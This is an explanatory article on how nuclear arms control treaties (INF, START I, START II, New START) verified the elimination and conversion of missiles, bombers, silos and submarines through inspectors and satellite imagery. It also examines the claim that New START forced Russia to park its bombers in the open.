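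On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The inspectors measured it and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to park the railcar in a building in the American compound while their governments talked. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls that the inspectors and Soviet guards threw a foam football while they waited. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (Lifflander 2015) also describes the factory's managers worrying about fines for late delivery.

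On 9 March the Americans asked the Soviets to open the canister instead. They shone torches along the missile and counted three stages, which suggested it was an SS-25. The railcar then left without a scan. The Federation of American Scientists reports that two more missiles left that day after only manual checks, and that Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries met at Votkinsk for five days and agreed on changes to the operating procedure. The machine was in use by the end of the month.

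Lifflander says the United States classed the incident as an ambiguity and not a violation. The older methods made this easier to accept, since inspectors had looked inside the first canister and measured the other two.

### Telling the missiles apart at their bases

The same confusion could arise at missile bases, because the Soviet Union converted some of its SS-20 bases for SS-25s. Inspectors there could tell the missiles apart by the pattern of neutrons they gave off, which differed because an SS-25 carried one warhead and an SS-20 carried three. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how an American team recorded reference measurements in the summer of 1989 at one base with SS-20s and one with SS-25s.

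On later visits, inspectors placed a detector outside each canister and compared the reading with the reference. If the two differed by more than 50 percent, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, regardless of the readings. The method worked only if the warheads were in place, so it could not have helped at Votkinsk, where the missiles left the factory without them.

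The United States also checked these bases by satellite. Up to six times a year, it could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the SS-25 garages at a base and display the missiles or launchers for satellites to photograph. It made six such requests in the first year.

### Was on-site inspection oversold?

Several American arms control specialists argued in 1988 that the public expected too much from inspection. Thomas Halsted, a former spokesman for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called it "oversold". He argued in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that an inspection may settle nothing. Suppose satellite images raised a suspicion, and the Soviets let in inspectors, who found nothing wrong. American officials might be reassured, or they might conclude that the Soviets had moved the evidence.

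Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner on the body that handled disputes under SALT, and Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, assessed inspections in *Beware the Trojan Horse of INF ‘Inspections’*. They argued that a visit is most reliable when inspectors can compare what they see with intelligence they already have, and least reliable when they know little beforehand, because the host can then mislead them more easily. They noted that after the First World War, more than 1,000 inspectors had failed to make Germany comply with the Treaty of Versailles.

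Graybeal and Krepon also opposed letting inspectors go anywhere. They thought the Soviets would use such visits to pry into sensitive American sites and would deflect American requests with counter-demands. The Reagan administration had already dropped the idea from the INF negotiations. Graybeal and Krepon wrote that the administration had thereby acknowledged that it could not determine how many missiles the Soviet Union had and that the Soviets could hide some from inspectors. They did support inspections at weapons plants, which would force a cheater to build missiles secretly elsewhere at much greater cost.

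Lajoie, who ran the American inspections, agreed with the sceptics that the main limitation was that inspectors could go only to the listed sites. His inspectors could say "with great certitude" what was happening there, but after a year of inspections he called satellites and other national technical means "by far the more crucial capability" because they covered the whole Soviet Union.

The first year's record supports this view. The Los Angeles Times reports that each side accused the other of about half a dozen minor violations. Most involved a single training missile or launcher that the owner had apparently lost track of until satellites spotted it. Inspectors who could visit only declared sites might never have found them.

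Satellites had limits as well. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘A Changing Relationship’*, Lajoie argued in October 1988 that the Soviet Union could not keep a secret SS-20 force because satellites would quickly detect its support facilities, training and test launches. That argument is persuasive for a working force, but not for a few missiles in a warehouse. The same article says that the Soviet declaration was fuller than what American intelligence had gathered on its own. If so, the Soviet Union could perhaps have left some missiles off the list without the United States noticing. SS-23s that the treaty data had not covered were later discovered in Eastern Europe.

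The better reason to doubt that the Soviets had hidden many SS-20s was that they had little to gain. As Halsted pointed out, the SS-25 could reach every target the SS-20 could, and the Soviet Union could build it openly. A hidden SS-20 would also have become less useful over time, because nobody could have tested it or trained with it openly. Graybeal and Krepon argued that military leaders lose confidence in weapons they have to store secretly in poor conditions.

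## How could a satellite confirm that a bomber had been destroyed?

The owner had to cut the bomber into large pieces and leave them in the open for two or three months, so that the other side's satellites could photograph them. A bomber cut into a few pieces is still recognisable, so one clear photograph taken weeks later can show both what the aircraft was and that it can no longer fly. Inspectors had to identify an SS-20 missile before its destruction, because burning it or blowing it up left little to recognise.

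### The START I procedure

Section VI of the START I protocol, in the text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, required the owner to bring the bomber to a declared elimination facility and do three things to it:

1. Cut off the tail section, with its tail surfaces, at a place "obviously not an assembly joint".
2. Separate the wings from the fuselage, at any place and by any method.
3. Cut the rest of the fuselage in two within the area where the wings attach, again obviously not at an assembly joint.

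The word "obviously" was probably there because the other side might see the cut only in a photograph. The same protocol omits the word from its rules for launch canisters and mobile launchers, which inspectors watched being cut up.

The protocol does not explain why it allowed the wings to be removed at their joints. The likely reason is that cutting the fuselage destroyed the structure that held the wings, so even intact wings could not have been reattached.

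Before the cutting began, the owner could remove the engines and anything else that was not part of the airframe, but had to leave any equipment the other side needed to confirm the bomber's type and category.

The bomber stopped counting toward the treaty's limits as soon as its tail was cut off, whereas an empty silo counted until its owner destroyed the shaft. This makes sense because an empty silo can take another missile, but a bomber without a tail cannot fly. The owner then had 60 days to finish the other cuts, and the remains had to stay in view for another 90 days. Satellites therefore had up to 150 days after the first cut to photograph the aircraft.

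The procedure did not work for the B-2, which is a flying wing and has no tail to cut off. According to an American legal analysis of the treaty, *START I*, the two governments agreed not to eliminate any bomber without a tail section until they had settled on a procedure for it.

### When could inspectors visit?

START I also allowed inspectors to check each bomber only once. They could inspect a bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles either before the first cut or after the last, but any other bomber only after the last cut.

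The extra option probably exists because a cruise missile bomber counted for many more warheads than other bombers, so the other side had good reason to examine it closely while it was still whole.

If inspectors came at the end, the owner could clear the wreckage away as soon as they had finished. If they came at the beginning, they could not return, and only satellites could confirm that the owner had completed the work. The other side could also send no inspectors and rely entirely on satellites it already operated, but the owner then had to leave the wreckage in place for the full 90 days.

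### The 365 B-52s

The largest group of American bombers went to Davis-Monthan in Arizona, where Soviet inspectors had earlier watched crews cut cruise missiles in half. On 24 June 1993 the Air Force authorised the destruction of 365 B-52s there, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in nuclear history*. Work began that August, 16 months before START I entered into force.

Crews stripped each aircraft of usable parts, then used a 120-foot crane to drop a 13,000-pound steel blade, nicknamed the guillotine, on it four times. As the protocol required, two cuts took off the wings and two divided the fuselage into three, leaving five pieces. The pieces stayed in place for three months so that Russian satellites could confirm the destruction, and the Air Force then sold them for scrap.

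By 1996 the United States had retired all the heavy bombers it planned to dismantle and moved them to one central elimination facility, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*. Having only one site to watch must have made the Russian analysts' work easier. They also knew roughly how many wrecks to expect, because the START I notification rules, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, required each side to tell the other how many bombers it planned to eliminate.

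### New START's single cut

New START required much less. The owner only had to remove or destroy one of the "basic elements of flight", according to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. It could cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, as long as the cut was obviously not at an assembly joint. The pieces then had to stay in view for 60 days instead of 90. According to the analysis, satellites could confirm the result, and there was also a 30-day period for inspecting a bomber that its owner altered and kept flying.

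START I had already allowed a smaller cut for bombers kept on the ground for training. The owner had to remove only a third of each wing or the whole vertical fin, and then leave the bomber in view for 90 days.

The United States used the New START procedure on 39 B-52Gs, an older model that the Air Force had already retired and stored in the Arizona desert. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Boneyard Surgery* reports that a State Department fact sheet listed 30 B-52Gs there as "deployed heavy bombers". New START treated every nuclear-equipped bomber as deployed unless it was a test aircraft or was at a repair or production facility. A retired B-52G could therefore still count as deployed until the United States cut off its tail.

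In December 2013, crews removed the tail from the last of the 39 B-52Gs, a bomber that had entered service in January 1960. They lifted the tail onto a custom-made cradle and set it 30 degrees off centre and at least six feet from the fuselage so that Russian satellites could verify the elimination, according to a photograph caption in the U.S. Air Force's *The final elimination of a B-52G*. The aircraft then had to stay in place for sixty days, according to Davis-Monthan Air Force Base's *The final elimination of a B-52G*.

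A narrow cut might not have shown up from orbit if the crew had left the tail in place. Moving the tail six feet (1.8 metres) away leaves a gap more than three pixels wide in an image where each pixel covers half a metre. Turning the tail helps even in a poorer image, because a 30-degree turn moves each tip of the tailplane forward or back by half its distance from the centre, which is four metres for a tip eight metres out.

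The Air Force did not have to scrap the aircraft after the visibility period ended. At the end of 2013, 97 B-52Gs cut up under the two START treaties were still in storage at Davis-Monthan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

A single cut leaves more scope for repair than START I's procedure. In principle, an owner could cut the tails off some bombers and the wings off others, then combine the good parts to rebuild a few. START I ruled this out because every bomber lost the same parts, including the middle of its fuselage. The American B-52Gs posed little risk of this kind because the Air Force removed the tail from each one, so none could supply a tail to another.

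### What did the photographs have to show?

A useful photograph had to show a bomber of the declared type, at the declared place, with a major part clearly separated from the rest. Analysts could identify the type from its size and shape, and could measure the severed piece and compare it with the known position of the assembly joints. They could also check that the number of wrecks matched the owner's notifications and that the number of intact bombers had fallen.

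Wreckage like this is hard to fake because a cheat would need both a convincing wreck and a way to hide the real bomber. The wreck would have to be a full-size model that looked right from every angle, at different times of day, for two or three months. Under START I, inspectors might also have visited it. The real bomber would have to stay out of sight indefinitely, so its crew could not fly it for training. A country with surplus bombers would find it much easier to cut up a real one.

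Decoys that work against a brief attack would not pass this kind of examination. Russia has tried painting silhouettes of its bombers on asphalt, according to the Lithuanian news report *Ant asfalto nupieštų siluetų neužteko* (Lrytas, 2026). An analyst with several weeks of photographs would soon notice that a painting casts no shadow.

Private groups now do similar work with commercial satellite images. The Insider's *Less than half of Russia’s prewar fleet of Tu-95MS strategic bombers remains* (2026) describes a Ukrainian analysis that found only 24 of Russia's 55 pre-war Tu-95MS bombers still operational in October 2026. An image of the Ukrainka air base from that month is sharp enough to show that one bomber has no propellers. *Satellite Photos Confirm Destroyed Russian Tu-95 Bomber at Engels Base* (Dubovyk, 2026) reported that in July a commercial image confirmed severe damage to another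 Tu-95 at the Engels base.

Both START treaties required damage to a bomber's airframe before the bomber stopped counting, because that damage is much harder to reverse than the removal of parts. Removing the propellers would not have been enough, since a mechanic can replace them, as with engines.

### How long is long enough?

Cloud is the main obstacle for a satellite that takes ordinary photographs. The effect of the visibility period can be illustrated with some invented figures. Suppose that a satellite makes one usable pass a week, that there is a 70% chance of cloud on each pass, and that the weather on one pass does not depend on the weather on the last. The chance of getting no clear view at all is then 0.7 multiplied by itself once for each pass:

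- Over 90 days, which contain 12 full weeks, it is 0.7<sup>12</sup>, or about 1%.
- Over 60 days, which contain 8 full weeks, it is 0.7<sup>8</sup>, or about 6%.

So cutting the period by a third makes a complete failure about four times as likely. Two passes a week would more than make up for this, reducing the chance of seeing nothing in 60 days to about 0.3%. The weather at the site matters even more. If the chance of cloud were 30%, which is more realistic for a desert, one pass a week for 60 days would fail less than once in 10,000 times.

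Cloudy weeks tend to come together, so the real risk in a region with long overcast winters would be higher than these figures, which are calculated as if each week's weather were independent. But radar satellites can image the ground through cloud, and under START I the bomber also had to stay in view while crews were cutting it up.

A long period also prevents the owner from exploiting the weather. The owner decides when to destroy a bomber, so it could time a display of only a day or two to coincide with forecast heavy cloud, but it cannot count on cloud for two or three months.

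### Did New START oblige Russia to park its bombers in the open?

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks near Russian air bases. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that Ukrainian government sources counted 41 aircraft hit and at least 13 destroyed. Satellite images and videos suggested that the drones had destroyed or damaged at least 11 bombers at two of the bases. The bombers had been parked on open tarmac, and people asked why Russia had not put them in shelters.

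One popular explanation for why Russia's bombers were parked in the open was that New START did not allow Russia to shelter them. Michael Flynn, a former US national security adviser, wrote on X that the bombers "HAVE to be out in full view due to nuclear treaty obligations", according to EurAsian Times' *"Sitting Ducks" For Ukraine!*. bne IntelliNews' *START missile treaty exposed Russia's nuclear bombers to Ukrainian drone attack* (2025) made the same claim. Daily Sabah reports that Top War, a Russian military website, used it to answer critics of the air force.

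The treaty text does not support this. In Article X of New START, reproduced in NTI's *New START Treaty*, each side promises not to use concealment measures that impede satellite verification, but the next paragraph exempts "the use of environmental shelters for strategic offensive arms". Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, made this point at the time and said that such shelters include hangars, according to a passage quoted on Wikipedia's *Talk:New START*, where editors were arguing about whether to repeat the claim.

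START I came closer to what Flynn described, but it required open display only on request. Under Article XII, in the text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, one side could ask the other to show all the heavy bombers at a chosen air base. The owner had 12 hours to bring them out, and the display ended 18 hours after the request. Each side could make up to seven requests a year, including those for mobile missile launchers, with no more than two for any one base. The owner could leave a bomber inside if maintenance or operations made it hard to move.

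Under the article, a bomber in a building is displayed by "removing the entire airplane from its fixed structure". The negotiators clearly expected some bombers to be kept in hangars. New START has no equivalent article.

The aircraft that Ukraine hit are further evidence against the claim. They included Tu-22M3 bombers, which Russia had also left outside even though no New START rule applied to them. The treaty lists only the Tu-95MS and the Tu-160 as existing Russian heavy bombers.

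A weaker claim, that the treaty made open parking the usual practice without requiring it, is harder to rule out. EurAsian Times reaches this conclusion, and quotes the Wall Street Journal as writing that Russia and the United States often park their bombers outside "both for operational reasons and as part of nuclear-treaty obligations". But the EurAsian Times article gives no direct evidence that the treaty caused the practice.

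Russia has since begun building shelters for its bombers. Lenta.ru's *В США удивились «беспрецедентному событию» ВКС России* (June 2026) quoted Thomas Newdick, a writer for the American publication TWZ, who called shelters for Russian long-range bombers unprecedented. According to Lrytas, the frames of three of the 16 planned hangars were standing at a base in the Saratov region by 12 October.

The drone threat is a better explanation than New START's expiry that February, though the timing might seem to support Flynn. Satellite images in RFE/RL's *The Coverup* show that Russia has also put up shelters at bases such as Millerovo, where military jets stood exposed in 2021.

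The confusion may have come from the rules for destroyed bombers, which did have to lie in the open. Podvig mentioned the neatly cut-up B-52s in Arizona in an interview for Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025). When Meduza asked whether Russia could declare the bombers that drones had destroyed as eliminated under New START, he thought it probably could, at least technically.

The American analysis of the treaty supports this answer. Under that analysis, weapons "disabled beyond repair", including those that would cost too much to repair, meet the requirement for elimination. START I was stricter, because the owner of a wrecked bomber still had to cut it up in the usual way, either at an elimination facility or where it lay.

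## How were silos, mobile missiles and missile submarines eliminated?

Under START I, crews dug out or blew up the tops of silos and cut the launch tubes out of missile submarines. The other side checked both by satellite. Mobile missiles and their launchers were easier to move and hide, so the owner had to destroy them in front of inspectors. But START I set no procedure for destroying the missiles removed from silos and submarines, and the United States kept many of the ones it removed.

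### Silos

The START I protocol, in the U.S. State Department text, gives the owner of a silo four things to do:

1. Move all missiles, missile containers and support equipment at least 1,000 metres away.
2. Open or remove the silo door, which starts a 180-day deadline for finishing the work.
3. Get rid of the door, then destroy the top of the silo, either by digging to a depth of at least eight metres or by blowing it up to a depth of at least six.
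4. Leave the hole open for another 90 days before filling it with earth.

Satellites therefore had up to 270 days to photograph a silo, compared with 150 for a bomber. The owner could slope the sides of the hole for safety during the work. The protocol does not explain why a hole made by explosives could be shallower than an excavated one, but a blast probably also cracks the concrete below the crater.

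The lower part of the shaft could stay in the ground, and the owner could fill it in at once. To use it again, the owner would have had to dig it out and build a new top and door, which satellites would probably have detected.

Similarly, for launch pads on open ground, the owner had to remove the equipment and then dig up or blow up a circle at least 20 metres across and two metres deep. For a silo used only for training, the owner just had to get rid of the door and destroy the structure at the top.

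### Submarines

A missile submarine had to go to a declared elimination facility with its launch tubes empty and their hatches open or removed. The tubes counted as loaded until the owner had removed every hatch and the casing around each one. The owner then had two options.

Crews could eliminate a submarine's missile launchers in two ways. The first was to cut out the whole missile section, the part of the submarine that holds the launch tubes, within 270 days. The second was to remove the tubes, their reinforcement and all the surrounding hull that they passed through within 180 days. With the second method, crews also had to cut each tube in two and leave the pieces in the open near the submarine until the work was complete.

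The submarine had to stay in view of satellites throughout the elimination process. If a country used the second option, the submarine had to stay in view for at least ten more days afterward, probably because the hull was still in one piece and analysts needed time to examine the gap.

The owner could then close the gap with a plain section of hull and use the submarine for something else. The rebuilt submarine had to look different from a missile submarine in satellite images, and any vertical tubes had to be too narrow for even the owner's smallest submarine missile. The procedure was a major shipyard job. New START later let the United States disable some tubes and leave them in place.

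### Mobile missiles

The Soviet Union had ICBMs that travelled on trucks and trains. To eliminate one, it had to bring the missile to an elimination facility, where American inspectors confirmed the type and then watched crews destroy it, much as they had with the SS-20.

START I added a check that the INF Treaty lacked. Every mobile ICBM had to carry a unique identifier, a kind of serial number, which inspectors read before destruction began. This let them record which individual missile was destroyed, as well as its type.

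Before inspectors confirmed the missile's type, the owner had to remove the reentry vehicles and could also remove the guidance equipment and the fuel. As under the INF Treaty, crews burned or blew up any stage that still held solid fuel and then destroyed what was left, along with the launch canister. They also had to destroy the mechanism that releases the reentry vehicles.

A country could also use up a mobile missile in an ordinary flight test, which the other side monitored with its own satellites and sensors. Unlike the INF Treaty, START I let the owner collect data from the flight, because it did not ban these missiles, but the owner generally had to give the other side the recordings.

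### The ban on lengthening a chassis

START I's procedure for eliminating a truck that launched ICBMs closely followed the INF procedure for the SS-20 launcher, including cutting 0.78 metres off the back of the chassis. START I also banned mounting, welding or otherwise attaching anything to the chassis "so as to increase the length".

The INF Treaty banned turning an SS-20 truck back into a launcher, but nothing in its elimination protocol stopped a workshop from lengthening the shortened truck for another use, such as a crane. The other side would then have had to work out what a full-length missile truck was for. Under START I, the added length was itself a violation, and an inspector could find it with a tape measure.

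A satellite might have missed the cut made to an SS-20 launcher. The launcher was 16.81 metres long, according to the treaty data in the US State Department's text of the INF Treaty, so the cut removed less than 5% of its length. That is less than two pixels in an image where each pixel covers half a metre.

START I also required crews to cut the severed piece of chassis in two, along with each mounting that had held the launching equipment. This made it harder to weld the original parts back on. The rule for the erector was slightly less strict, since crews had to cut only its framework, not every component.

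The ban came too late to affect the SS-20 trucks, because the Soviet Union had finished its SS-20 eliminations in May 1991, two months before START I was signed.

Launchers on trailers and railcars had a simpler rule, because crews had to cut the whole trailer or railcar in two.

### Why did submarines not need inspectors?

A silo can't be moved or swapped for another, so a photograph of a hole at the right coordinates shows which silo was destroyed. A photograph can't identify a truck-mounted missile with the same certainty, because the missile looks like every other one of its type and spends much of its time inside a canister or a building. As with the SS-20, inspectors had to identify it before it was destroyed.

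A submarine moves too, but START I still left verification of its elimination to satellites. Submarines are few and very large, so a country can hardly build a spare one in secret. Dismantling one also took months in the open, and the missing section was easy to see from above. START I also banned underground facilities that missile submarines could enter, so a country could not have hidden one in a tunnel.

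The choice between verification by satellite and by inspectors depended on whether a satellite could identify and count the object, not only on whether the object could move. Shelters for mobile missiles did not move, but the negotiators allowed for both methods. The owner had to destroy the shelter's foundation and leave it visible for 90 days or until inspectors visited.

### What happened to the missiles from the silos?

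START I called for missiles from silos and submarines to be made inoperable but, unlike for mobile missiles, let the owner choose the method. The owner could also keep such a missile in storage.

The likely reason for the difference is that a missile built for a silo is hard to fire without one, and satellites would probably spot a new silo during the months it took to build. A spare mobile missile needs only a truck, which is much easier to hide.

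START I instead required spare missiles to stay at declared sites, and storage facilities for a silo missile generally had to be at least 100 km from any base with silos for that type. It also banned systems for reloading launchers quickly.

START I therefore verifiably reduced the number of silo missiles that each country could fire, but not necessarily the number it owned. A country that left the treaty might already have had the missiles for a larger force and needed only the launchers. For example, the US Air Force stored its retired Minuteman II silo missiles for use in tests and other military programmes, according to Brookings' *Retiring a Minuteman ICBM (LGM-30F)*.

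### What START II would have added for the SS-18

The Soviet SS-18 was the largest missile in either arsenal and could carry ten warheads. START I required the Soviet Union to eliminate 154 SS-18 silos within seven years, but let it keep 1,540 warheads on the remaining missiles, enough to fully arm 154 of them.

START II would have eliminated every SS-18, including spares. Russia would have had to cut up every missile and canister in front of American inspectors, or use the missile to launch an object into space. A 1997 amendment set the deadline at the end of 2007.

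Russia could have kept up to 90 of the silos for smaller missiles. To convert one, it would have had to do two things:

- Pour concrete into the bottom of the silo to a height of five metres.
- Fit a ring no more than 2.9 metres wide near the top, in such a way that nobody could remove the ring without destroying it.

The concrete would have made the silo too short for an SS-18, and the ring would have made it too narrow. The ring would still have left room for the replacement missile, whose canister could be no more than 2.5 metres wide.

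Concrete at the bottom of a shaft is not visible from a satellite, so this conversion needed inspectors. They could either watch the whole pour or measure the silo's depth before and after it. Because a false floor with empty space beneath it could pass the depth measurement, START II also allowed inspectors to use agreed equipment to confirm that the concrete filled the full five metres. They could return later to measure the ring.

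None of this came into effect, because START II never entered into force.

### The American silos

In September 1991 President Bush ordered all 450 Minuteman IIs off alert within 72 hours. The Air Force already wanted to retire them because of rising repair costs, according to the National Park Service's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991*. Their silos were split equally among three bases, in South Dakota, Missouri and Montana.

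The Air Force removed the missiles and sensitive equipment, then handed the sites to the Army Corps of Engineers for demolition, according to another National Park Service page. Contractors salvaged steel and other equipment. The first implosion took place on 8 December 1993, almost a year before START I entered into force. *Last Minuteman II missile silo imploded* (Poole, 1997) reports that seven people turned keys at the same moment to implode the last Minuteman II silo, in rural Missouri, on 15 December 1997.

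Sources disagree about how many Minuteman II silos the United States destroyed. Brookings says 449, which is every silo except one, which became a museum. But the National Park Service says the Air Force converted the 150 silos in Montana to hold the newer Minuteman III. That leaves 299 destroyed in South Dakota and Missouri, which matches the Los Angeles Times (2000) figure of about 300.

The missiles for Montana came from Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the Air Force then had the 150 silos destroyed. Crews had imploded about 70 by September 2000 and expected to finish by the end of 2001. START I thus let the United States keep the silos it preferred and destroy others.

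The work was cheap by military standards. Brookings puts the cost at about $189,000 per silo, or some $57 million for 299. The Grand Forks project cost $13.8 million, according to the Construction Equipment Guide. That works out to $92,000 per silo, even though the price also covered 15 launch control facilities. The higher figure may include work the Air Force did to prepare the sites before handing them over.

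### Who paid in Russia and Ukraine?

The United States paid for its own demolition work and, through the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, for part of the work in the former Soviet Union. Congress created the programme in 1991 to help the Soviet successor states secure and destroy their weapons. It helped pay to destroy silos and bombers in Russia and Ukraine.

Between 1990 and late 1996, the former Soviet states cut their ICBMs from 1,398 to 966 and their submarine missiles from 940 to 664, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This put them well on the way to START I's limits five years before the deadline.

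START II would have required further cuts. Its original text set a deadline of 1 January 2003 for the final cuts, or the end of 2000 if the two countries agreed on an assistance programme within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1996 that the two presidents had agreed to aim for an earlier date, which would require the United States to pay for Russia's destruction work.

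A rough estimate from American prices helps explain why Washington was willing to pay. At $189,000 per silo, destroying 154 SS-18 silos would cost about $29 million. Each silo held a missile with up to ten warheads, so the cost would be about $19,000 for each warhead that Russia could no longer launch from them. The actual cost would have differed because SS-18 silos are larger than Minuteman silos and Russian labour was cheaper. Destroying the missiles as well would have cost more, because crews first had to drain their liquid fuel and dispose of it.

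## When was a weapon disabled instead of destroyed?

START I let a country convert a bomber instead of destroying it, and New START also let it convert the launch tubes of a submarine that stayed in service. The treaties also let countries keep some weapons as museum exhibits or ground trainers. Conversion saved expensive equipment, but it was harder to confirm than destruction and easier to undo.

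### START I's rules for bombers

START I sorted heavy bombers by whether they could carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles, other nuclear weapons, or only conventional weapons. Converting a bomber moved it to a less heavily armed category, which could reduce the number of warheads counted for it from ten to one.

The US State Department's text of the START I protocol required the owner to do three things:

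1. Alter every weapons bay that could hold the forbidden weapons so that it no longer could.
2. Remove or alter the external attachment joints, where the weapons or the pylons that hold them fix to the aircraft.
3. Move the bomber straight to a viewing site, without flying it.

The other side then had 20 days to inspect the bomber. When the inspection ended, or the 20 days ran out without one, the bomber changed category and could fly again. The conversion rules do not rely on satellites to confirm the work, presumably because a satellite cannot see into a weapons bay.

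The protocol does not specify how to alter a bay or a joint. Inspectors had to judge what a converted bomber could no longer carry, whereas they could measure the 0.78 metres of chassis missing from an SS-20 truck.

A measurement could sometimes still help inspectors check a claim. Some B-52Hs had two extra joints under the wing, which the United States said were for a package of electronic instruments. In a 1996 statement reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002), the United States offered to let inspectors measure the distance between the joints to show that a cruise missile pylon would not fit. For a spare joint on Russia's Tu-95MS16, the same set of statements contains only an assurance that nobody intended to hang cruise missiles there.

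### The B-1B, from nuclear bomber to conventional one

The B-1B is the clearest case of a lasting conversion. Under START I it still counted as a nuclear bomber, but one without long-range cruise missiles. The United States had covered the joints where pylons would attach, which presumably helped show that the aircraft belonged in the category where each bomber counted as one warhead.

The United States handled even a repair to the covers through diplomacy, because inspectors could see them. In May 1996 it told its treaty partners that engineers had found a safety problem in how the covers were attached. Crews would strengthen the bonding, remove the flexible sealant around the edges and leave a drain hole open in the circular cover. Work on the whole operational fleet would take about six months. According to U.S. Department of State documents, the new covers would look slightly different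 to inspectors, but the bomber's treaty status would stay the same.

New START allowed the United States to take the B-1B out of the nuclear count altogether. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the United States had to show Russia a converted B-1B, and the features that distinguished it from a nuclear one, within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The two sides recorded those features, and inspectors could look for them on other B-1Bs.

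Once the United States had converted the last nuclear B-1B, the treaty's limits would no longer apply to any B-1B. Russia could still visit one of the two B-1B bases each year and inspect up to three aircraft of its choice.

Converting the whole B-1B fleet made compliance easier to verify, because nuclear equipment on any B-1B would then have been evidence of a violation.

The B-1B remains in use as a conventional bomber. Two months after New START expired, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversees nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, still described it as "non-nuclear" in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (Gebara, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Plans to Keep B-1s Through 2037, Fly B-2s Longer* reports that B-1s took part in the 2026 war against Iran. Cutting up the B-1Bs would also have satisfied the treaty, but the United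 States would have lost a working bomber.

### What New START changed

New START gave the owner more freedom in how to convert a weapon. It listed some procedures for bombers and submarine launch tubes, but the owner could also develop its own. If the other side had questions about a new procedure, the two governments would discuss them in the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, and the owner would demonstrate the procedure there. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the owner could keep using the procedure in the meantime.

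In return, the owner had to exhibit the first converted item of each type. Every converted bomber then stayed on the ground at a viewing site for a 30-day inspection period, ten days longer than under START I. A submarine with converted tubes had to be available at its base for 30 days.

Under New START, the United States could disable some of a submarine's missile tubes and leave missiles in the others, without the shipyard work that START I had required. TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* explains that the treaty counted each tube as a launcher. Disabling four tubes therefore lowered the American total by four, while the submarine kept its nuclear role.

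A bomber without its tail needs no second inspection, but a converted weapon can be converted back. New START therefore provided for later checks:

- On a visit to a base with both nuclear and converted B-52Hs, Russian inspectors could choose up to two of the converted ones to examine.
- Converted tubes on missile submarines stayed open to inspection for the life of the treaty.
- Four submarines that the United States had already rebuilt to carry cruise missiles were open to six inspections in all, with no more than two for any one submarine.
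- Five silos at Vandenberg in California, which the United States had converted to hold missile defence interceptors, had to be exhibited once, and once more if Russia asked.

The negotiators evidently did not expect conversion to be permanent. According to the analysis, several of these visits were meant to confirm that nobody had "reconverted" the weapons.

### Exhibits, trainers and drilled missiles

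A missile in a museum posed a similar problem, since it looked like a weapon and might become one again. The INF Treaty dealt with this mainly by keeping the numbers small. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* let each side display 15 missiles, which would have been a tiny reserve compared with the 1,846 that the Soviet Union destroyed.

START I required the owner to make a weapon intended for display "inoperable and unusable", but did not specify how. The other side had 30 days to inspect the weapon before it went on display. It might still be repairable, which is presumably why an owner that withdrew it from display had to eliminate it.

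The owner of a bomber used as a ground trainer also had to cut it up like any other bomber once crews no longer trained on it. New START was less demanding and treated an exhibit or a trainer that could not fly as eliminated if the owner had made it inoperable.

Inspectors took exhibits seriously. At a museum in the Washington Navy Yard, Russian inspectors noticed that a Poseidon submarine missile on display was not on the American list of exhibits. The United States replied in December 1995 that it was an inert mock-up that had stood there since 1980, and promised to add it to the list.

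Under START I, some real missiles could also be eliminated with very light damage. In 1996 the United States agreed that Russia could eliminate a liquid-fuel submarine-launched missile by removing its guidance system, draining and neutralising its tanks, and making two holes at least 10 to 15 millimetres wide through the main engine nozzle. The missile then had to lie in the open for 60 days.

Holes that small would not show up in a satellite image, and a workshop could perhaps have replaced the nozzle. The risk was tolerable because a submarine missile, like a silo missile, is of little use without its launcher.

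### Could Russia confirm the American conversions?

New START's limits took effect on 5 February 2018, and Russia objected the same day to how the United States had met them. The objection concerned B-52H bombers and the launch tubes for Trident missiles on American submarines. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) quotes Russia's notification that it "cannot confirm that these strategic arms have been rendered incapable" of nuclear use.

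The United States had converted 41 B-52Hs by March 2017, according to Scappatura and Tanter. Of these, 30 are in the active fleet, ten are in storage and one was lost in an accident. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* lists 14 Ohio-class submarines with 20 missiles each. Each submarine was built with 24 tubes, and the United States converted four of them under New START, according to Military Machine's *Columbia Class vs Ohio Class Submarine*. Across the 14 submarines, that makes 56 converted tubes.

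Together the bombers and tubes come to 97 launchers, about 12% of the 800 the treaty allowed. If Russia had refused to recognise any of the conversions, it could have argued that the United States was well over the limit.

A Russian letter from 2018 lists what the Air Force did to each B-52H. The Wall Street Journal obtained the list, and TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* quotes it. Crews removed a switch used to enable nuclear weapons by code, along with its interconnection box. They fitted a plate to stop anyone reinstalling the switch, removed some cable connectors and capped the wire ends.

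Nothing on that list damages the airframe, and all of it sounds replaceable. An inspector could see that the switch was gone and the plate was in place, but could not test the remaining electronics. Scappatura and Tanter think this was the point of the Russian complaint.

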